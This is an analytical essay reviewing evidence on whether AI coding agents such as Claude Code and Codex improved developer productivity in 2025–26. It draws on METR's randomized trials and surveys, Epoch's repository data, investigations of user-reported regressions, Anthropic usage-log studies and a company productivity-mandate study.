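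Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, made this last point in a reply that Willison published. Rush also noted that earlier trials found speedups among developers with similar or less experience with their tools, so inexperience alone can't explain why this trial found a slowdown. Over 90% of the developers in this trial had prompting experience, which most outside reviewers had considered the important skill before they saw the results. According to a defense of the trial on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better Cursor users by the end. The forecasters predicted a large speedup even though METR had told them that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor before.

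These replies are more convincing against a short learning curve than a long one. The experts' forecasts show that the slowdown was a surprise, but they don't rule out that practice would have removed it. Some of the earlier trials used simple, self-contained tasks, such as writing a basic web server, on which beginners might do well. Rush accepted that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn and said the trial doesn't really address them. Someone who uses an agent for four hours every working day passes 50 hours in less than three weeks. By December 2025, many regular users had probably had far more practice than almost anyone in the trial.

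Domenic Denicola had hardly used agents before, but he doubts that this slowed him down much, since he found Cursor's agent easy to learn. But he didn't write standing instructions to teach the agent jsdom's conventions, because he didn't expect them to be worth the effort for nine AI-allowed tasks. He thinks that would change if he could use agents in his day job. A short trial therefore includes the time people lose while learning a new tool but leaves out much of what they could gain by adapting to it.

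His other problems had different causes. When he gave Cursor a link to a web specification, it didn't convert the page into text that the model could easily use, which is a weakness of the harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted in adding a constant that isn't in the specification and responded to his objections with counterarguments, which is a weakness of the model. Practice might have helped him work around both, but a new release could have fixed either without his learning anything.

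METR staff have not settled the question either. Kwa wrote in July 2026 that inexperience partly explains the result, but gave no new evidence.

### The follow-up

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results of METR's second trial, which covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. By the time of this trial, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

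| Group | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrected posts that presented the 18% as proof of a productivity boost.

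The evidence that AI had become more helpful is somewhat better than the evidence for a speedup. For the returning developers, tasks with AI took 0.82 times as long as tasks without it, down 31% from 1.19 times in the first trial. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for this fall would run from about 5% to 50%. They aren't fully independent because ten people took part in both trials, and the 1.19 figure also includes six who didn't return. Still, chance alone doesn't explain the change well.

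The returning developers seem to have gained more than the new ones, which might mean their extra experience helped. But the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate, and the two groups worked on different kinds of projects.

### Developers and tasks that the trial missed

The main problem was a selection effect, meaning that the people and tasks in the trial differed from those left out. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, so METR (2026) lost many of those who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed also said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI.

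One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and ten ordinary ones that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on the ordinary ones. All the work takes 40 hours by hand and 21 with AI, a saving of almost half. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 5%. Even with all 11 tasks, METR's regression would give only about 23%, because it averages the percentage change per task instead of comparing total hours.

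If the developer would never have done the 20-hour task by hand, AI made new work possible rather than saving 18 hours, and that work may have been worth much less than 20 hours of the developer's time. For this reason, METR (2026) has since surveyed developers about value and speed separately.

Some developers were also less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. If developers give up on the hardest of these tasks, the completed ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

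Running agents in parallel caused another problem. Suppose two tasks take 90 minutes each by hand, and a developer completes both in two hours by running two agents at once. If the developer records two hours for each task, AI will appear to have made them 33% slower, even though they did three hours' work in two. METR considered this less serious than the missing developers and tasks, but it affects the users who have most changed how they work. Denicola thought running agents in parallel was the best hope for gains on projects like his.

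METR thinks that these effects probably make its estimates too low, and that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers who refused to work without AI for $50 might have done so for $150, so the refusals may not all be due to better agents. Based on its surveys and interviews, METR attributes most of them to higher expectations.

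Those expectations are also a form of practitioner testimony. The developers who turned down paid work to keep using AI were clearly serious and had come to depend on it, but their refusals don't measure how much time it saved them. Developers in the first trial also believed that AI sped them up, and most of them kept using the tool that had slowed them down.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's public data to see how much the missing cases might matter. Across the sample, AI reduced task time by 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most had a 25% reduction.

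TFD then assumed that half of the developers and half of the tasks were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those that AI had helped the most. This gave an overall time reduction of about 20%. TFD deliberately made choices that favored large effects, including the one-hour cutoff, and didn't calculate how uncertain the results were. METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which would lower the figure. But the missing tasks may be unlike any in the sample. For example, AI might shorten a task from 20 hours to two, a 90% reduction that no reweighting of the submitted tasks could account for.

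### Why the two trials can't separate the causes

Between the trials, the returning developers gained access to better models and harnesses and had months to practice. Each trial compared working with AI to working without it, but neither tested the new models with unpracticed users or the old models with practiced ones.

The table below uses a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and treats the new models and harnesses as one package. The first and last columns come from the trials, and the middle columns show what four explanations would imply.

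| Explanation | Old AI, little practice | Old AI, more practice | New AI, little practice | New AI, more practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI mattered | 119 minutes | 119 | 82 | 82 |
| Only practice mattered | 119 minutes | 82 | 119 | 82 |
| Both mattered equally | 119 minutes | 99 | 99 | 82 |
| Neither helped without the other | 119 minutes | 119 | 119 | 82 |

All four fit the trials equally well. In the first row, someone who changed their mind was reacting to a real change in the AI. In the second, developers could have had the whole improvement months earlier with the AI they already had, which would be a large deployment overhang. In the last, the gain can't be divided between the new AI and the practice, because removing either would remove all of it.

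The follow-up also can't show whether there was a jump in November 2025. Its main estimates combine tasks from the whole period since August, and its intervals are so wide that even monthly estimates would be too imprecise to detect an ordinary model improvement.

Filling in the table from other studies doesn't work well either, because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the literature on AI coding assistants and counted 187 measures related to productivity. The typical study used only five.

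### What a better trial would look like

To fill in the two middle columns, researchers would have to vary model version and user experience independently. They could recruit programmers who have never used agents and randomly choose half of them to practice for, say, 100 hours. Everyone would then do a series of tasks in the same harness, using an older or a newer model chosen at random for each task. Comparing the models within each group would measure the effect of the model, and comparing the groups on the same model would measure the effect of practice. Researchers could also see whether the newer model helped practiced users more than beginners.

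The researchers could also hide the model's name, so that a famous release wouldn't change how much users trust it. Since nobody would have to work without AI, fewer people should refuse to take part. But the researchers would have to run the trial while the company still offers the old model, and people who practice with one model for 100 hours may learn habits that don't suit the other.

Such a trial would also need many participants. Each person can try both models but belongs to only one practice group, so the precision of the estimated practice effect depends mainly on the number of people, not the number of tasks. With four equal groups of independent results, estimating how much practice and a new model reinforce each other takes four times as many results as estimating the model's average effect with the same precision.

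No trial published by early December 2026 appears to have done this, but two made useful changes to METR's original design. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave everyone the same task and randomly assigned them one of two models, so nobody had to work without AI. The pilot varied the model but not the user's experience. METR is also looking for alternatives to trials, and in one test it used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff to try to estimate an upper limit on the gains from agents.

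Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) randomized people instead of tasks. It recruited social scientists who had not adopted coding agents, gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. This design avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's follow-up, because nobody had to give up a tool they already relied on. It also gives participants time to practice, though newer models came out as they gained experience.

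After six months, the researchers with free access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Social science papers take a long time to write, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers. The two groups' use of AI also differed only modestly. For example, 42% of those with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering Claude Code, which may be much smaller than the effect of using it regularly.

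Anthropic also followed around 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. They produced more research than researchers who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

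## How accurately users report their own gains

METR's trials were too small to show what changed in a single winter, so most of the evidence comes from asking users. Their answers can be useful even if they are inaccurate, as long as the errors are known. For example, if users always overstate their gains by the same amount, their reports can still show that the gains have changed.

### What 349 users reported

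Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their work was overall). METR worded the value question in three ways. In one version, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

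The median reported speed gain was 3 times, and the median value gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The median answer therefore differed almost as much between wordings as it did between March 2025 and March 2026.

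The comparison between years is safer because the wording stayed the same, but it relies on memory. People who have since changed their minds about agents can't easily remember what they thought a year earlier. In his February post, for example, Karpathy didn't mention that he had been using agents daily in October. Someone who remembers the past that way will give too low a figure for 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than it was.

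The recalled 1.3 also matches what developers in METR's first trial believed in early 2025, when AI was actually slowing them down. If respondents remember their old belief correctly, the 1.3 they recall was too high, and the real improvement could be larger than they report. Either way, estimates for two dates a year apart can't show whether the gain came all at once in November.

The sample is also unusual. METR found people through GitHub, universities, X and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The medians therefore come from people who use these tools a lot and were willing to fill in a long survey about them.

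### Why speed overstates value

A person can truthfully report a speed gain of 3 and a value gain of 2, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) describes an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI.

| | Documents | Pull requests |
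|---|---|---|
| A day's work without AI | 4 | 0.8 |
| A day's work with AI | 4 | 4 |

The second day's work would take 24 hours by hand, so the engineer is working 3 times as fast on those tasks. But nobody would have written four pull requests a day if each took five hours by hand. The first day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of eight, which is only 1.67 times as fast.

The gain in value lies between these two figures. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix of tasks and done 1.67 times as much of everything, so the mix they chose must be worth at least 1.67 times the old day. Before AI, the engineer could have produced a third of the new day's work but preferred the old mix, so the new day can't be worth more than 3 times the old one. The exact figure depends on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If the value of a day is the square root of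 the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by a factor of 2.24.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the general model, in which the ranking holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. Someone who wrongly believes that AI is good at a task may do more of it and produce less value than before.

METR calls work a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick, and it adds much less value than the time saved suggests. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The academic's speed gain for the week is 3.9 times, even if hardly anyone needs the website. Karpathy's 30-minute dashboard could be a Cadillac task.

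METR expected many such cases in its survey and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger. Some people may have been thinking of speed when they answered the questions about value. If so, even the figure of 1.4 to 2 is too high.

### Checks on the answers

METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the developers who had felt faster while working more slowly, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate. It could also have made them too cautious, or AI may be less useful for their kind of work.

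METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. Another two made claims that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little detail to judge.

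Seven doubtful answers hardly affect the median of 349 answers. Doubtful reports matter more in public posts, where a claim of a tenfold gain gets more attention than one of 1.4-fold.

Respondents with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, as did heavier users. Learning would produce this pattern, but so would disappointed users quitting. People who have spent months on a tool may also overstate their gains because they want to believe the time was worth it.

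The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI tools for a month. Nobody had to pay, though, and some people offered more than their entire estimated salary, so the figure may overstate how much they gain. METR still found people's answers broadly consistent with one another. Its automatic checks flagged at least one oddity in about two-thirds of responses, but it considered only 10 of the original 359 bad enough to discard.

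### Estimates from finished work

Researchers can estimate time savings from what users produced instead of asking them how much time they saved. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. GPT-5 read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the parts that succeeded. METR divided this by the time the person had spent and got estimated speedups of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks done with Claude Code.

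These figures are closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the gain. METR's staff gave Claude Code some tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. For one employee, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated hours in a small sample. Staff also spent part of the day on other things. Someone who codes 4 times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done overall. People are also usually quicker in their own specialty than the general engineer described in GPT-5's prompt.

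METR's measure of time spent may inflate the savings further. METR counted only ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, so half an hour of reading the agent's code without typing could add very little to the measured time.

METR checked GPT-5's estimates against only 34 human ones. GPT-5's were usually within a factor of two or three of these, and mostly too high. When several staff members estimated their own savings over a few days, every answer was below the central estimate from the transcripts. So users don't always report larger gains than other methods show, though these staff members, too, knew about METR's earlier results.

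The savings ranged from 1.5 to 13, even though all seven colleagues used the same harness in the same month. Some of this variation must come from differences in their tasks. But the person with the largest saving had at least 2.3 main agents running at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. A user who learned to work that way could report a dramatic improvement without any change in the model.

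Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public repository where OpenAI develops Codex. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each day that one of 41 core contributors worked.

| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
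|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The sharp rise after New Year fits what programmers were saying at the time better than it fits a jump on the day of a November release. If the share of 24-hour days had reached 5.1% when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out on 19 November, and work was spread evenly over the quarter, the average for the last quarter of 2025 should have been about 2.8%. That is above the 2.0% upper end of Epoch's interval for that quarter.

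The fivefold increase also makes the change look larger than it was for a typical day. Very productive days are rare, so a modest general improvement can make them several times more common. If the estimated hours follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the figures in the table imply that the median day rose from about 3.8 hours' worth of work to 5.0, an increase of roughly a third.

Epoch, too, treats its hour estimates as an upper limit, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built different things. The three AI judges ranked the pull requests very similarly by size, but for the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

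Code volume gives another estimate that doesn't rely on users' opinions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output there, assuming that a line of code represents as much work as it used to. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's own estimate from METR's first trial was that AI made code changes 1.2 to 2.6 times as long, which alone would reduce the increase from 8 times to between 3 and 7 times.

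### Reports that a model has changed

Users' reports of their own gains can rarely be checked. But when users report that a tool has suddenly got worse, the company sometimes investigates and publishes its findings. In these cases, users have mostly been better at noticing a change than at judging its size or cause.

| Complaints | Product | What the company found |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | Claude | Three faults in the systems that run the models |
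| September–October 2025 | Codex | No single large cause, but several small faults and changes in how people used it |
| March–April 2026 | Claude Code | Three changes to the harness |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Two faults that OpenAI did not describe |

Users sometimes noticed problems that Anthropic's own tests had missed. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither automated tests nor staff's everyday use at first reproduced the problems users reported in spring 2026. The users were right, because a change Anthropic had released on 26 March contained a bug. The change was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but Claude Code kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session.

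People described an agent that was forgetful and repeated itself, which is what such a bug would cause. Others complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug was responsible, because the deletions stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed. Nobody had told users about the bug, so their reports amount to an accidental blind test. Reports about Anthropic's decision on 4 March to make the model think less by default were not blind, because Claude Code displayed a message explaining the change.

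However, it takes reports from many users to reveal a problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary grumbling. One bug at first sent only 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Anthropic began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, so most users who said Claude seemed fine were probably also right.

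Users' explanations were less reliable. Some accused Anthropic of deliberately lowering quality to save money, which the company denied (quoted in Willison, 2025). In spring 2026 many people again blamed the model, but the faults were in the harness (Willison, 2026). People could make the same mistake about an improvement, for example by crediting Opus 4.5 with gains that came from a change to Claude Code.

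Estimates of size varied even more. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". When Anthropic tested the last of its three changes, an instruction to write less between steps, the worst result it published was a 3% drop on one evaluation. The complaint and the 3% figure aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic gave no such figure for the memory bug. A small loss of reliability at each step can also make many long jobs fail, so someone running long jobs may have described their own experience accurately. But a reader who had only the complaint could not have guessed the 3% figure.

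The Codex complaints of autumn 2025 are harder to score. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, had a team investigate the problem full-time for a week. His report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), describes slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It also describes changes in how people used Codex. More sessions had become so long that Codex had to summarize and clear its own history, which lowers accuracy, and users were connecting more outside tools to it. Some of the decline that users noticed may therefore have come from their own habits.

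Users also said that Codex had become slow, but OpenAI's records showed that response times had improved. The team attributed the complaints to the model sometimes retrying a task with longer and longer waiting times. The investigation missed that, since 1 October, Codex had been removing certain settings from the programs it ran. On some computers, this made the programs fall back on much slower methods without any error message. John Zachary Fitch, a user, traced the fault in January 2026. In one test he describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI merged a fix the next day and credited him in the release notes.

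This fault can't explain the complaints from September, and it affected only certain setups. But it shows that a company's failure to find a cause is weak evidence that users imagined the problem. Something similar happened in May 2026, when people complained about GPT-5.5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked that such reports sometimes turn out to mean that a user "got used to the current level of magic" (Altman, 2026). A day later, Sottiaux announced that his team had fixed two issues that could explain the previous 48 hours of complaints (Editor J, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*).

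Altman's explanation is still plausible in other cases. Complaints about Opus 4.7 continued for weeks after Anthropic withdrew the faulty instruction. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user found "no trace left" of the model that had been so impressive in its first days. After a new model impresses people, they tend to give it harder work, so it fails more often even though it is just as good.

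These cases probably make users look somewhat more accurate than they are. Companies investigate when users complain loudly, and a week of searching in any large software system will turn up some faults, whether or not they caused the complaints. To work out how often users raise false alarms, a company would have to search just as hard in a month with few complaints, and would also need to know about changes that nobody noticed.

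A proper blind comparison would randomly give people one of two models without telling them which, and ask them to say when the model changed. Rerunning the same tasks is easier, though it tests the model instead of the user. Stet's *GPT-5.5 High Regression Check on GraphQL-go-tools* (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on the same 21 programming tasks on 5 May and 18 May. The model solved 19 the first time and 18 the second, a difference that could easily be chance. But the second run came after OpenAI's fix, so it is weak evidence about the two days people had complained about.

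All these complaints were about tools getting worse, which is probably easier to notice than improvement. Users see an agent fail at work it used to manage, but they may not notice that an agent is better until they give it a harder job. Willison, for example, went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. The people who praised Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 over the winter also knew which model they were using and what others had said about it, unlike the Claude Code users who noticed a bug before Anthropic did.

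## Usage records that follow users over time

Usage logs don't depend on people's memory or judgment. Studies of these logs mostly find that longer or heavier use goes with better results. It is harder to say how much of that is learning, because the models improve while the logs accumulate, and people decide for themselves when to start, how much to use a tool and when to quit.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

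Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

This rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that better models alone should have produced a sharp jump at each launch. It suggests that experienced users were also learning to trust Claude and giving it more ambitious tasks, while the product improved. It concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can do more than users let them do.

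However, a jump in the model can also produce a smooth curve. Suppose users can leave a new model alone for twice as long as the old one, but each week only a fifth of those who haven't yet tried it on a bigger job do so. After one week 20% have tried, after four weeks 59%, and after eight weeks 83%. The chart would rise gently for two months, although the model changed in a day and users learned only that it was better. A better model may also finish the same work sooner, which shortens turns and hides the improvement. Apart from Sonnet 4.5 at the very start, Opus 4.5 was the only leading Anthropic model released during the period, so there was only one jump to look for.

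The growth before Opus 4.5 is more informative because that release can't have caused it. Growing trust could have caused it, but so could Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code 2.0, which came out just as the rise began. The overall pace also fits steady model progress. The longest turns grew by a factor of at least 1.8 in roughly 100 days, and METR's doubling time of 131 days would give a factor of 1.7. The match may be a coincidence because the two measures are so different, but it shows that user learning isn't needed to explain growth of this size.

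The 99.9th percentile also depends heavily on who is using the product. Suppose enthusiasts account for 5% of all turns. Of their turns, 2% last over 25 minutes and 1% last over 45, while nobody else's turns last more than 25 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then 25 minutes. If the enthusiasts' share of turns doubles to 10%, it rises to 45 minutes, even though everyone works as before.

Something like the reverse seems to have happened from mid-January, when the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that newcomers changed the mix of users. It also suspects that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, the holidays had probably helped lengthen the turns earlier.

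Anthropic also compared users by experience, measured by number of sessions. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving any of its actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead, which would save some of the checking time in the delegation rule. But they may interrupt more because they give Claude harder tasks. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing that setting.

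Everyone in this comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February, so the most experienced users were also unusually keen. Their later sessions also used newer models. The share of sessions with auto-approval can therefore rise with experience even if practice doesn't make anyone more trusting.

### How large is the deployment overhang?

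The best evidence for an overhang comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff may have been stepping in more than necessary in August, or Claude may have needed less help by December, since Anthropic released two major models during those months. The success rate also relies on Claude's own judgment of which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded.

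Anthropic contrasts its longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because an agent may do five hours of human work much faster. Even if the units matched, the gap would not prove an overhang. Under Ord's first model, an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours has a 90% horizon of about 45 minutes, so someone who needs 90% reliability is right to hand over no more than that.

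An overhang exists only when delegating more work would already be worthwhile and users still don't do it. To measure it, researchers would have to get people to give the same model more work and see whether this saved them time. Turn lengths can't measure this because they reflect only what users chose to delegate, not what would have happened if they had delegated more.

### Do longtime users succeed more often?

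In March, Anthropic (2026) published a report on learning curves that measured success instead of autonomy. Anthropic sampled Claude conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Both groups could use the same models.

Longtime users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. When Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrowly defined task, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. So longtime users' choice of tasks and models doesn't fully explain their higher success rate.

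Long-time users may still differ from newcomers in ways other than experience. Anthropic notes that early adopters are more likely to be programmers and that the data leave out everyone who signed up and then quit. Quitting alone could account for the whole gap. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed 60% of the time and the other half 40%. If two-thirds of the less successful half quit within six months and everyone else stays, the average success rate among the remaining users rises from 50% to 55%. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, so the gap may partly reflect how Claude judges success.

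Even if learning explained all 4 points, the effect would be small compared with the changes described in that winter's conversion stories. But this is an average over all kinds of conversations, including questions about sports scores and ideas for party food, so it is weak evidence about long coding jobs, where small improvements compound.

Longtime users were also less likely to hand Claude a whole task and more likely to work through it with Claude. In Claude Code, however, more experienced users tended to give the agent more freedom. What people learn may therefore depend on the product, and someone who has chatted with Claude for two years may still be a beginner with agents.

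Users' knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than how long they have had an account. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each session and rated how well the user understood the task. An accountant who can't program is rated an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce, and a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust language is rated a beginner.

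Under the strictest measure, verified success, a session counted only if Claude judged that the user had got what they wanted and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%, when compared on sessions from the same month, on the same kind of work and of similar value. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else.

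Because the comparison is made within each month, new models can't explain the gap. But Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcript, and one of its clues to expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A smooth session may therefore make the user look more expert than they are.

If the gap is real, expert testimony applies less well to other people, since someone who doesn't know the subject will get much less from the same agent. But the gap doesn't explain why the experts changed their minds. Karpathy understood his own code as well in October as he did in December, so something else must have changed his.

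Anthropic also found changes over those seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. In sessions that produced code, success rates rose both for people in software jobs and for everyone else, and the gap between them stayed at about five points. Either better models or several months of practice could have raised both groups' success rates.

### The "2× mandate"

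*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a much smaller group for much longer. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on spending on Cursor and Claude Code, so the researchers regard it as an unusually favorable case.

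One dataset covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI and how much. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. New hires don't explain the increase, since the 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output by a factor of 2.3.

To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences model:

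log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁ × Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂ × Postₜ + error

Here yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i opened in month t, and αᵢ is that developer's usual level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used Cursor or Claude Code, and Post is 1 in months after the mandate. The model compares each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. The model uses logarithms, so a coefficient of b (b "log points") means output is multiplied by eᵇ.

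The mandate itself went with an increase of only about 10%. The estimated effect of using AI depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Log points | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Equation above | 0.354 | 42% |
| Same, with a separate term for every calendar month | 0.201 | 22% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator | 0.162 | 18% |
| Borusyak imputation estimator | 0.132 | 14% |

The last two methods compare adopters only with colleagues who haven't adopted yet, so that people already gaining from AI aren't in the comparison group. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they treat the company-wide rise of early 2026 as an effect of the date. The estimates are also likely to be too low because 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had opened at least one pull request that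 the company labeled as AI-authored. AI therefore probably raised output, but by an uncertain amount.

### Does the gain grow with practice?

A single average can't show whether people improved after they started. The researchers therefore split the gain into an immediate jump and a part that grows with use:

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁ × Adoptedᵢₜ + β × log(1 + CumAIᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + θ × Postₜ + error

CumAI is the total number of lines that AI had written for the developer by the end of the previous month. At the level of use in April 2026, the adoption jump contributes 0.14 log points, accumulated use 0.45 and the mandate −0.05, for a total of 0.54, or 1.72 times the old output. He and colleagues prefer a stricter version with a separate term for each calendar month, in which the jump contributes 0.11 and accumulated use about 0.27, for a total of 0.38, or 1.46 times the old output.

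Accumulated use supplies most of the gain in both versions, but this is weaker evidence for learning than it seems because the equation's logarithm weights the first lines heavily. With the first version's slope of 0.041, a contribution of 0.45 corresponds to roughly 60,000 AI-written lines, and the first 1,000 account for 0.28, well over half. An agent can write 1,000 lines in an afternoon, so much of the gain attributed to accumulated use could arrive by the second month. For example, a developer who starts on the 25th gets little benefit that month, and the equation then attributes part of the next month's improvement to accumulated use.

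The researchers also estimated the gain month by month. Developers produced 1.51 times their earlier output three months after starting, 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine, whereas gains from practice typically level off.

The late rise from 1.55 to 1.99 could come from long practice, better models or whatever else changed at the company in the winter of 2025–26. The AI logs begin in February 2025 and the study ends in April 2026, so only developers who started by July 2025 could reach nine months of use. They reached it between November 2025 and April 2026, when Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 came out, while three-month results can come from as early as May 2025. The month-by-month estimates control for the mandate but not for each calendar month, so they can't separate these explanations.

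### Why the releases couldn't be separated

He and colleagues tried to separate the models from the practice by adding a term for each of three releases:

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γ₁ × Sonnet45ₜ + γ₂ × Opus45ₜ + γ₃ × Opus46ₜ + β × log(1 + CumAIᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + θ × Postₜ + error

Each term applies from the first full month after the release onward, so its coefficient measures an additional step. As a check, the researchers ran the statistical model with a single fake release in August 2025, when no new AI model came out. The second column of results adjusts for seasonal patterns such as holidays.

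| Release | Estimated change in output | With seasonal adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | −12% | −3% |
| Opus 4.5 | −19% | −11% |
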